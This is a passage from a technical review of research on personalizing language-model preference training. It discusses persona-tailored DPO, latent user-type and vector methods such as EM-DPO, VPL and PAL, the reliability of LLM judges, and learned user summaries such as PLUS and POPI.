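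This pattern comes almost entirely from Anthropic HHH. On the other two datasets, the tailored model's advantage averages about 18 whether the persona comes from a chosen or a rejected answer. With the repetitive outputs removed, ordinary DPO beats the tailored model on Anthropic HHH when the persona comes from a chosen answer. With these filtered results, the tailored model's average advantage across all three datasets falls to 6.4 for personas from chosen answers and 17.4 for those from rejected ones. The tailored model still does better with less common needs, but its advantage with common ones is small and depends on the dataset.

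The comparison also doesn't show that the content of the personas mattered during training. Only the tailored model was trained with personas, one with every prompt. The experiments didn't include a model trained on the same pairs with mismatched personas, which would have separated the effect of a fitting persona from the effect of practice with the format.

Larger models may need this training less. Balepur and colleagues compared the persona-tailored LLaMA-8B with LLaMA-405B, which had only five examples in its prompt and no extra training. The larger model led by a combined score of only 2.3 on BeaverTails, but by 24.3 on Mnemonic and 91.0 on Anthropic HHH. The tailored model has less than 2% as many parameters, so it is much cheaper to run.

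### Eight students and 144 personas

To test the method on needs that people had written themselves, Balepur and colleagues recruited eight undergraduate, master's and doctoral students who already used language models. The researchers picked twelve queries from BeaverTails and Anthropic HHH that students might ask, such as requests for help with a job search. Four students worked on each dataset, and each wrote three different personas for every query in it, 144 in total. The students then rated answers from the tailored and ordinary DPO models, both of which had received the persona. They gave each answer one score from 1 to 5 for how well it addressed the query and another for how well it fit the persona.

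On BeaverTails, students found the tailored model's answers significantly more personalized, and both models addressed the queries well. On Anthropic HHH, students rated the tailored answers only slightly more personalized and slightly worse at addressing the query.

These results are important because the students who judged the answers had written the personas themselves. Training on invented personas can therefore help a model follow real ones. But each dataset's result depends on four students, and ratings by the same student or for the same query aren't independent. The students also didn't use the answers for an actual task. The study tested whether a model could follow a persona that a student had already written, but not whether it could infer that persona from the student's choices.

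### Where the added information comes from

A persona inferred this way describes someone who could have made the choice, not the annotator who did. Let $x$ stand for the prompt, the two answers and the label, $z$ for the annotator's actual reason, and $m$ for the persona. The teacher model, LLaMA-405B, writes $m$ using only $x$ and what it learned in its own training. It knows nothing else about the annotator, so

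$$P(z \mid x, m) = P(z \mid x)$$

Anyone who already knew how likely each reason was, given the label, would learn nothing from the persona. A small model doesn't know these probabilities, so it can still learn from the teacher's guess. It learns the teacher's general knowledge of which kinds of people like which kinds of answers.

The votes don't affect the personas either. The researchers write a persona for each answer by presenting it as the chosen one, so the brownie answers would get the same two personas whether annotators split 73 to 27, 99 to 1 or 27 to 73. The vote only decides which answer and persona go into the training data. Persona inference therefore can't distinguish populations that vote the same way. If many of the personas are practical, that means many answers would suit practical people, not that many users are practical.

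In earlier work that Balepur and colleagues cite, GPT-4 also wrote the tailored answers, which requires a teacher model that is already good at personalization. Balepur and colleagues instead take the answers from existing preference data, where people's choices determine which ones the model learns from. This is useful for memory aids, because a language model may not know what helps students learn.

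Balepur and colleagues treat following a persona and finding out which one fits a user as separate research questions, and they focus on the first. In their system, the user or another program has to supply the persona.

Each persona is also inferred from a single choice, which several reasons could usually explain, but it gives its reason with no sign of doubt. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found a similar problem when a model inferred traits from people's chatbot conversations. In 54% of the 1,225 cases they examined where annotators weren't sure an inferred trait was right, the model had turned narrow evidence into a lasting trait, such as concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French.

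More examples from the same person should help, because they rule out reasons that fit only one choice. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), a model takes two of a person's questions and the answers they preferred, then writes one paragraph about who the person might be and another about their likely preferences. In preliminary experiments, adding the rejected answers made no significant difference. If that holds more widely, the model infers personas mostly from people's questions and preferred answers, and makes little use of the comparison that a pairwise label records.

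### How far to trust the judge

Apart from the student study, all the evidence for persona tailoring comes from Prometheus's judgments. To check these, two of the authors judged personalization in 50 comparisons, choosing one answer, the other or a tie. Prometheus's choices matched theirs 62% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. The two authors also agreed only moderately with each other, so no judge could have matched both of them every time.

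If the judge's errors are random, they hide real differences between models, and persona tailoring may work better than it appears to. A consistent bias could create differences that aren't there. One of the paper's other comparisons gives a reason to suspect bias. It compared ordinary DPO with few-shot prompting on BeaverTails. Neither method used personas, yet DPO won 49.5% of the personalization comparisons and lost 18.0%. DPO's usual style may suit the personas from chosen answers. But the judge's question also covers whether the answer addresses the prompt, so a better answer can win on personalization without being more personal.

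LLM judges may also reward visible personalization more than people do. In their study of chatbot conversations, Zhang and colleagues had models write answers using relevant facts about a user. People judged these answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges gave them inflated scores. Models also counted 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did. A judge with this tendency might favor an answer that keeps mentioning the user's practical nature, even if the user would find it tiresome. The people in this study were annotators judging on a user's behalf, so the user might have felt differently.

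Like the judge, the eight students preferred the tailored model on BeaverTails, so the judge's bias is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Both had mixed results on Anthropic HHH. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, particularly on Mnemonic, where no students rated the answers.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

Developers can also ask annotators why they chose an answer. Balepur and colleagues recommend this for specialized subjects such as memory aids, where models are worse at guessing the reason.

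Some datasets already contain people's reasons for their preferences. In Community Alignment, the five-country dataset by Zhang and colleagues, annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, or roughly 100,000. One annotator preferred an answer for its measured advice and for recognizing that children develop at their own pace. PRISM's participants also gave written feedback, but usually about a whole conversation, so it's harder to connect to a particular choice.

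*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on written reasons improves a reward model. Annotators compared the answers in HelpSteer2, rated how strongly they preferred one, and explained why in writing. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model to read two answers, write a justification like the annotators' and name the better answer. They compared it with a version trained only to name the better answer. The table shows how often each model picked the known better answer in RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs.

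| Training target | Overall | Close calls in chat | Safety | Math and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification and choice | 88.1% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| Choice only | 90.0% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |

Training on the reasons lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points. It helped slightly with chat comparisons where the answers were close in quality, which most resemble the training data, but hurt most in math and coding. Accuracy rose from 86.1% with one justification per pair to 88.1% with up to three. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can work out why an answer is better more effectively on its own than by copying people's explanations. They warn that their dataset was small and the explanations had no fixed structure, so other data could give a different result.

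Recording how strongly annotators preferred an answer was more useful. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scored 91.5%, and giving more weight to strong preferences raised this to 92.7%.

The experiment doesn't show whether reasons would help a model serve different users. RewardBench treats the same answer in each pair as correct for everyone, so a model can't score higher by learning that some people want brevity and others want detail. The training data also left out the pairs with the most disagreement, where written reasons might have shown what each side wanted.

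Reasons written by a language model have produced better results. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds machine-written explanations of why one answer is better to preference training. It reports that this works even when the explanations come from the model being trained or a smaller one. A smaller model probably has little knowledge to pass on, so part of the benefit may come from directing the trained model's attention to differences it could already recognize. The explanations are about why one answer is better in general rather than who would prefer it, so they address a different problem from personas. The result doesn't contradict the one from Wang and colleagues, who trained a model to judge answers rather than write them.

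### Can annotators explain their own choices?

The reason a person gives for a choice isn't necessarily what led to it. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices, those who didn't notice wrote justifications that were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". After the swap, this person praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. A developer who collected these justifications couldn't easily pick out the false ones.

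Wu connects this to an older experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. They described differences that didn't exist, and none of them mentioned position. An annotator who tends to pick the second answer could likewise sincerely give an explanation that wasn't the real reason for the choice.

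The same problem can affect people who had no real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues point to decades of research in which people answered questions without having an opinion or formed one on the spot. Asking such annotators to explain their choice may produce a reason they didn't have when they made it.

However, some participants in Wu's experiment who didn't report a swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so not all the justifications were invented. Those reasons preserved information that the swapped label had lost.

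A stated reason can be tested against the same person's other choices, unlike a persona inferred from an anonymous label. If an annotator says they picked an answer because it was short, they should tend to prefer short answers elsewhere. Half of Community Alignment's annotators made at least 67 comparisons, so a developer could check whether their explanations predict choices the model hasn't seen. A reason that fails this test may still be correct for that one choice, but it isn't a good basis for a lasting profile.

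## How can a model learn hidden user types from each person's choices?

When a developer knows which labels came from the same person, they can look for a pattern across that person's choices. Several methods use these linked labels to estimate which group a person belongs to, or to describe the person with a short list of numbers. These methods don't require the person's age, nationality or reasons for choosing.

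### Sorting people into types

EM-DPO, the algorithm Chidambaram and colleagues used to compare choices between two options with choices among three, assumes a fixed number of user types and trains one language model for each. A developer needs to know which users belong to a type to train its model, but also needs the model to work out who belongs. EM-DPO therefore uses expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that starts from a rough grouping of users, then alternates between training the models and estimating who belongs to each type.

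In the first step, the algorithm estimates how likely each person is to belong to each type. It uses DPO's implicit scores to calculate how probable each of the person's choices is under each type's model. It then multiplies these probabilities together, and multiplies the result by the type's share of the population. Dividing by the total for all types gives the person's weight for type $k$:

$$\gamma_k = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_\ell \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

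Here $\eta_k$ is the share of type $k$ and $P_k$ is the probability under that type's model. Suppose there are two equally common types, and a user has made three choices. The first type's model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and the second type's model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The user's weight for the first type is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.096}{0.156} \approx 0.62$$

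The third choice fits the second type better, but the first two outweigh it.

In the second step, the algorithm retrains every type's model with DPO on everyone's labels, counting each label in proportion to its annotator's weight for that type. This user's labels count 0.62 toward the first model and 0.38 toward the second. Each type's new share of the population is the average of its weights over all annotators. The algorithm then recalculates the weights with the new models. Chidambaram and colleagues ran five of these rounds.

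If the models started as identical copies with equal shares, they would all assign the same probability to any given choice. Each person would then have equal weights across the models, so the models would stay identical. The researchers therefore start from groups found by K-means, a method that clusters similar data points. They warn that the result depends on this starting point and that the algorithm may settle on a poor solution.

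They also tested EM-DPO on simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of the 1,500 training users answered 32 polling questions, with answer probabilities taken from national surveys. For example, a simulated Mexican supported using the army against drug traffickers 84% of the time. The table shows how often the trained models favored the answer a user had chosen. For methods that train several models, it uses the model that suited each country best.

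| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one model for all | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means groups, one model each | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One model per country, true countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO averages 73.5% across the four countries, compared with 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Training with the true countries raises the average to only 74.0%, so there was little room for any method to improve.

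EM-DPO produced a wider average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers than training with known countries did. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO may have found hidden groups within the countries, but there were none to find, because all the simulated users from one country drew their answers from the same percentages. The wider gap more likely means that the models were more confident without being more accurate.

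### Describing a user with a vector

A small number of types can't capture every combination of tastes. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead describes each user with a latent vector, a list of numbers that the system learns to assign by itself.

Variational preference learning (VPL) has two parts. An encoder reads a few labeled pairs from one person and outputs an average and a spread for each number in the vector. The reward model then scores an answer using both its text and a vector drawn from that distribution. In training, the encoder reads some of a person's labels and the reward model predicts another choice by the same person. The two parts learn together by maximizing

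$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \text{labels}) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $z$ is the vector, $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$ is a standard bell curve that is the same for everyone. The first term is larger when the vector helps predict the person's choices. The second term penalizes the encoder for moving away from the bell curve, so a few labels should produce an unusual description only if it improves the predictions.

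Training a single model on many users' scores is also difficult because comparisons don't fix the scale of the scores. One user's might range over 100 points and another's over 2. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that answer to the others in the data. This average is in effect a Borda count for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1. Using these averages improved results in simulated robot tasks, such as steering toward a goal that only some users wanted.

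In the language experiments, the researchers tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot on their scores. They simulated users from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had scored answers on several qualities. In one test, half the users always preferred the more helpful answer and half the more honest one. A reward model based on GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of their choices with VPL and 49.8% when it gave each answer the same score for every user. With four types of users, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%.

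The researchers had removed the pairs on which all the simulated users agreed or had no preference. With two types of user, the types disagree on every remaining pair, so a single score can't do much better than chance. The results show that a few labels can reveal which standard a simulated user follows, but not how much VPL would help when people agree on most pairs.

### When the vector stops mattering

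Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can stop using the vector. The encoder then gives every user the same distribution, and the reward model scores answers from their text alone. Statisticians call this posterior collapse. It can happen because the text already predicts many choices, while a vector inferred from a few noisy labels adds little at first. Giving everyone the same distribution then reduces the penalty to zero.

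Kim and Kim check for this by simulating a user with opposite tastes. They swap the chosen and rejected answers in every pair a person labeled, then run the encoder again. If the vector carries information about the person's tastes, it should change. In a working model, each average roughly changes sign and the spread stays the same, whereas a collapsed model produces the same vector as before.

Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds a penalty during training whenever the encoder doesn't behave this way. It also gives the vector a more flexible distribution than a bell curve and adjusts how strongly the vector affects the score. The table compares the methods on simulated users with the same types as in the VPL experiments, using an 8-billion-parameter model.

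| Simulated users | Single score | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

VPL collapsed with four user types at every penalty strength Kim and Kim tried. In the run shown here with two types, it didn't collapse, and more than 90% of the numbers in its vectors varied from user to user. But it was only 0.1 points more accurate than a single score, so vectors can differ between users without being useful.

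These results are much less favorable to VPL than the original ones. The single-score model reached 62.6% with two types, compared with about 50% in the original test, so the new data probably included more pairs on which the types agreed. Personalization helps less when the types agree, and even SPL's advantage was only 1 point with two types.

### Placing users among prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, allow each user to be a blend of several types. In one version of their method, every user has an ideal answer, represented as a point $a$, and an answer scores higher the closer it is to that point. The ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes, $p_1$ to $p_K$, that all users share:

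$$a = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Suppose people differ only in how long they want answers to be, and the two prototypes have ideal lengths of 50 and 400 words. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would have an ideal length of 155 words. A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so the same user can want a short answer to a factual question and a long one to a request for advice.

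PAL pools all users' labels to learn the prototypes and how to measure distance. For a new user, it keeps these fixed and learns only the $K$ weights.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of users in the training data and of new users. PAL received ten labels from each new user. P-DPO, an earlier method, learns settings for each user or group in its training data but treats all new users alike.

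| Method | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO, separate settings for each user | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| P-DPO, five groups | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

With 20 labels, PAL predicted new users' choices about as well as those of users it had trained on. But in this version of the dataset, most users prefer the longer summary and the rest prefer the shorter one, so a few labels are enough to tell the two groups apart. PAL's 36-point lead over P-DPO for new users mostly shows the value of using those labels at all.

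The researchers also tested PAL on real choices between AI-generated images. It predicted 70.5% of them, compared with 68.0% for PickScore, the best earlier model. But they report that PAL could beat earlier models with only one prototype, meaning one taste for everyone, so the gain didn't come from personalization. They suspect that strict instructions to annotators had removed much of the disagreement. When they artificially created two groups, one preferring red-tinted images and the other blue-tinted ones, PAL reached 95.2%, compared with 75.4% for a model with one prototype.

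### Scores made from shared features

Another approach writes each user's score as a weighted sum of features that all users share:

$$r_u(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, f_k(x, y)$$

The features $f_k$ might correspond to practical detail or a friendly tone, but the method learns them from the labels without naming them. The weights $w_{u,k}$ show how much user $u$ cares about each one. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) calls this the standard model in personalization research.

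Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe), which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this formula with weights that can't be negative and must add up to 1. If it has only one feature, such as practical detail, it can't represent a user who dislikes detail. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allow negative weights and split each user's weights into two parts:

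$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is shared by the whole population and $\delta_u$ is the user's personal deviation. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single score for everyone, so a developer can measure how much the personal part contributes.

Eldagla and colleagues tried this on 200 annotators from Community Alignment, half of whom had supplied at least 225 pairs. An existing reward model predicted 64% of the test choices, and their method predicted 67%. Removing the personal deviations changed the method's accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement came almost entirely from a better shared score. The result was the same for the 37 people with at least 250 pairs.

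On PRISM, scores fitted to a user also predicted that user's choices no better than scores fitted to another user chosen at random. On Community Alignment, LoRe did worse than the existing reward model. It fitted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but predicted only 61% of new ones, which suggests that it had memorized the training data. LoRe's published results were better, but Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers told them a data-preparation bug had affected those results.

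A method that finds no personal preferences may just be unable to detect them, so the researchers also tested theirs on invented users with known tastes. It predicted 91% of these users' choices using personal scores and 52% using one score for everyone. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. PRISM therefore has enough labels per person to reveal a strong preference of this kind.

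The result is a reason to doubt that success with simulated types will carry over to real people, but it doesn't mean that real users all want the same thing. Their preferences could be weaker than the artificial ones, or too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. The features also come from the internal calculations of a reward model trained to give one score for everyone, so they may represent what people agree on better than what divides them.

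### How many labels each person must supply

The number of labels needed to tell which type someone belongs to depends mostly on how much the types differ. Suppose two types are equally common, and on every pair the first type chooses answer A 70% of the time and the second type 30% of the time. After ten choices, a typical user of the first type has chosen A seven times, which makes the first type $(7/3)^4$, or about 30, times as likely as the second, a probability of 97%. If the types instead choose A 55% and 45% of the time, a hundred typical choices give a probability of only 88%.

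Describing a blend of types takes more information than choosing between two. As noted earlier, learning a user's tastes from scratch takes more labels the more features there are. Chen and colleagues prove that for one version of PAL, the number of labels grows with the number of prototypes instead, because everyone's labels help to learn the shared parts. If there are enough users in the training data, the error in predicting a new user's choices is at most roughly proportional to

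$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of labels from that user. Twice as many prototypes therefore require about twice as many labels for the same guarantee, and halving the error takes four times as many. The formula leaves out constants, so it doesn't say whether a user needs 10 labels or 200. In a simulation with blended tastes, new users needed about 40 labels before PAL predicted their choices as well as those of the users it had trained on.

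A developer who only wants to know which answer is best on average needs fewer labels from each person. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must compare the same two options on the same task. The earlier results on anonymous labels showed that one comparison isn't enough.

With several comparisons per person, a developer could estimate each person's score gap from how often they chose each option. But someone who chooses the same option every time would appear to have an infinitely strong preference. Aiyer and Shao avoid this by estimating the gap as

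$$H_W - H_{d-W}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

where $W$ is the number of times that the person chose the first option out of $d$ comparisons, and $H_0$ is 0. Someone who chooses it three times out of four gets an estimate of 0.83, and someone who chooses it all four times gets 2.08. Individual estimates are rough, but averaging them over many people gives a result that quickly approaches the true average gap as $d$ increases.

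In the earlier example with three types of user, the medium summary narrowly beat the long one in the vote, although its average score was 0.33 lower. With one comparison per person, the formula puts the medium summary ahead by 0.006 on average. With three comparisons per person, it correctly puts the long summary ahead by 0.004, and with eight, the long summary's lead grows to 0.12.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of comparisons each person must make grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between two options' average scores. Halving the gap adds a fixed number of comparisons per person, and no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Halving the gap still requires about four times as many people. In another version of their method, most people make only a few comparisons and a randomly chosen minority make more.

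Few existing datasets contain such repeats. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user. The method also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent. It recovers only the average user's ranking, so it can't personalize answers.

### Starting with a new user

Before a new user has made any choices, EM-DPO can estimate the user's type only from each type's share of the population, and PAL can use the average weights of its existing users. A model that must answer without knowing the user's type has to combine the types somehow, and how to combine them is a question of fairness as well as prediction.

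VPL starts with a short survey. In the language tests, it used two to eight labels per user, drawn from a small fixed set of pairs. If nearly everyone prefers the same answer in a pair, a new user's choice reveals little about their tastes, so a developer should ask about pairs on which users disagree. In a simulated robot task, Poddar and colleagues chose the pairs expected to reveal the most about the vector and needed half as many questions to reach the same performance.

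With so few labels, one careless answer can change the description of a user. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) therefore estimates a bell curve from each label and multiplies the curves. More uncertain estimates count for less, and the combined curve narrows as labels accumulate.

Other methods limit how far a new user's estimated preferences can move from the population's. *P-GenRM* (2026) groups existing users into prototypes with K-means, then trains the prototypes to predict choices so that they can help with users who have given little feedback. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which personalizes image generation, splits each user's weights into a shared average and a personal deviation, as Eldagla and colleagues do in a similar way. It also limits the size of the deviation.

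This kind of caution is useful but may leave little personalization. Eldagla and colleagues also learned deviations for 60 people whose labels they had left out of training. With five pairs per person, the deviations made predictions 1.2 points less accurate because they fitted noise. The drop in accuracy disappeared with more pairs, but even with 50, predictions were no better than with the shared score alone.

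### Choosing the number of types

Developers usually choose the number of types by trying several and checking which best predicts choices they held back from training. A model with too few types groups people with different tastes together, while one with too many has little data for each type. In a simulation with several known prototypes, PAL was about 7 percentage points more accurate with multiple prototypes than with one. It was also better at identifying the true number of prototypes when each user supplied more labels.

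Chidambaram and colleagues chose four types for both datasets. Accuracy showed no clear trend as they added types, so they relied on the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, which grew little beyond four types. Four matches the number of countries in the polling data, but the personality data contained only three types, so the number that works best is not a reliable count of the groups in a population. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, because each type can require its own language model.

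The researchers acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum and that types are an approximation. PAL's blends are more flexible, but they can't represent preferences outside the range of the prototypes. In the example with ideal lengths of 50 and 400 words, no set of weights can represent someone who wants 600. Chen and colleagues suggest updating the prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this for future work.

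### Numbers that users can't read

A user can't check a vector such as (0.7, −1.2) to see whether it describes them correctly. The numbers may not even have a fixed meaning. Suppose that one training run learns the features "detail" and "warmth" and gives a user weights of 3 and 1. Another run might learn the features "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", with weights of 2 and 1. Both produce exactly the same scores, since

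$$3d + w = 2(d + w) + 1(d - w)$$

where $d$ is an answer's detail and $w$ its warmth. Eldagla and colleagues point out that their own method has this problem. The user's combined preferences are the same in both runs, so a developer can study those, but not the separate weights.

When Poddar and colleagues plotted VPL's vectors, the vectors formed clusters that matched the simulated user types. The researchers could label the clusters because they had created the types. With real users, a developer would have to guess what the users in a cluster have in common, perhaps by reading the answers the model scores highly for that cluster. A type in EM-DPO is a little easier to examine because it has its own model, which can write sample answers.

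Correcting a mistake is just as indirect. A user can't tell VPL or PAL that they have stopped eating meat; they can only make new choices until the numbers change. In the example where one type chooses answer A 70% of the time and the other 30%, ten typical choices put the odds that a user belongs to one type rather than the other at 30 to 1. If that user's tastes then switched to the other type's, it would take about ten more typical choices to bring the odds back to even.

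## Can a user's history be turned into a written profile that guides the model?

A short text can replace the list of numbers that describes a user. One language model reads the user's past choices or conversations and summarizes what the user seems to want. Another uses this summary when scoring or writing answers for that user. For the teacher who often asked about transport and storage, a line such as "wants practical detail on logistics" could lead the model to include packaging advice in its brownie answer.

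But the summary has to pick out details that are relevant to the user's choices. "Likes baking" may also be true of the teacher, but it doesn't help the model choose between the two brownie answers. Several methods therefore judge a summary by how well it predicts the user's choices.

### Training a summarizer and a reward model together

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, introduced a method called Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS). It trains a summarizer with 3 billion parameters alongside a reward model with 0.5 or 3 billion. Each round has four steps:

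1. The summarizer reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary, $z$.
2. The reward model reads the summary and scores two answers to another prompt, where the data show which one the user chose.
3. The summary earns a reward of $\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen} \mid z) - r(\text{rejected} \mid z)\big)$, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes summaries with high rewards more likely.
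4. The reward model trains on the same choices and summaries with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

The reward in step 3 is the usual reward-model penalty with its sign reversed. If "likes baking" leaves the two brownie answers tied, it gets a reward of −0.69. If "wants practical detail on logistics" puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, it gets a higher reward of −0.13, so the summarizer learns to write more lines like the second one.

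PLUS needs to train both the summarizer and the reward model. In a test with two types of simulated user, it predicted 69.4% of choices correctly. Accuracy fell to 59.9% when only the reward model was trained and to 53.5% when only the summarizer was. It was 59.3% when the reward model was trained but the summaries came from GPT-4o, a much larger model that hadn't been trained on this task.

*RLPF* (2024), an earlier method, uses a similar reward. It keeps the predicting model fixed and rewards a summary when that model can use it to predict the user's next activity.

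### How much PLUS improves predictions

Nam and colleagues report that reward models using PLUS are 11% to 77% more accurate than ones that give a response the same score for every user. The table shows their results with the smaller reward model. In the Pets data, half the simulated users want to hear about dogs and half about cats. In the other columns, the simulated users value qualities such as helpfulness or honesty, as in the VPL experiments.

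| Information about the user | Pets | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single score) | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| VPL's vector | 100% | 58.4% | 54.2% |
| Past choices, unsummarized | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% |
| PLUS summary | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% |
| The user's true type, in words | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% |

The 11% is a relative gain, from 56.25% to 62.45% accuracy (about 6 percentage points) with four types and a larger reward model. Across both of the harder tests, the gains were 6 to 11 points. The 77% refers to Pets, but the paper's own results show a relative gain of 126% there. Neither figure is very informative, because a single score for all users does no better than chance when tastes are exactly opposed, and every other method that used the history also scored above 96%.

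In the harder, more useful tests, PLUS did as well as a reward model that was given the user's true type when there were two types, but closed only about half of the gap to that model when there were four. VPL barely improved on using a single score for all users, much as Kim and Kim found.

PLUS also adapted to a new subject. After training on dogs and cats, the reward models were tested on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted these users' choices correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model given the past choices directly and 44.8% for VPL.

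The gains were much smaller with real people. PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices in new conversations by PRISM participants whose other conversations were in the training data, compared with 59.8% for a single score. A model that learned an average and a spread for each answer, without any information about the user, reached 61.8%. All the personalized reward models did poorly with participants who weren't in the training data.

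### The 72% win rate

Nam and colleagues also gave PLUS summaries to GPT-4o, without training it further, and had it answer new prompts for 308 PRISM participants whose data PLUS hadn't trained on. These answers won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. With GPT-4.1, the figure was 69%.

A reward model, rather than a person, evaluated these answers, using each participant's ratings of qualities such as factuality and creativity from PRISM's opening survey. A reward model with this information predicted only 62.6% of participants' choices, so these evaluations are a rough guide to what participants would have preferred.

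The summaries may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the particular user. Many include a preference for detailed, balanced and factual answers, which would suit most PRISM participants. Giving GPT-4o another participant's summary would show how much of the gain depends on the summary matching the user.

In a separate test, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 predicted which answer a new participant had chosen. A summary of the participant raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1, the stronger model, scored 74.35% with or without one.

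### Writing summaries for any model

*POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces PLUS's reward model with a language model. Its summarizer reads a few of a user's labeled pairs, or other information such as posts and demographic details. It writes a summary for a second model, the generator, which answers the user's prompts.

The training signal is the DPO loss, except that the generator is given the summary and the frozen starting model isn't. In the first stage, the generator stays fixed as well, so the loss depends only on how much the summary changes the probability of each answer. If the summary makes the user's chosen answer twice as likely and leaves the rejected one unchanged, the loss falls. The summarizer writes several summaries for each user, and training favors those with a lower loss than the others. A penalty for moving away from the original summarizer keeps the summaries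 readable and also turned out to make them shorter. An optional second stage trains the generator to use the summaries.

POPI was tested on users with known personas, which only the judge, GPT-4o, could see. ELIX covers scientific explanations at five educational levels, Review covers media reviews and Roleplay covers open-ended dialogue. The table shows how often the judge preferred each method's answers to those of the original model without personalization.

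| Information about the user | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled pairs, generator fixed | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Untrained summary, generator fixed | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| POPI summary, generator fixed | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Labeled pairs, generator trained | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| POPI summary, generator trained | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

The labeled pairs added over 3,000 tokens to each prompt, while POPI's summaries added between 53 and 321.

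Chen, Liu and colleagues then gave the summaries to eight other models without training those models. On ELIX, POPI's average win rate was 70.8%, compared with 63.1% for the labeled pairs. But DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet did better with the pairs, so some capable models may be able to use information in the pairs that the summaries leave out. Transfer was weakest on Roleplay, where the average win rate was 52.6% and Claude's answers won only 37.6% of the time.

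### Testing guesses about a user

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for writing a user's profile without training any model. The method is meant for users who have labeled only about 5 to 15 pairs.

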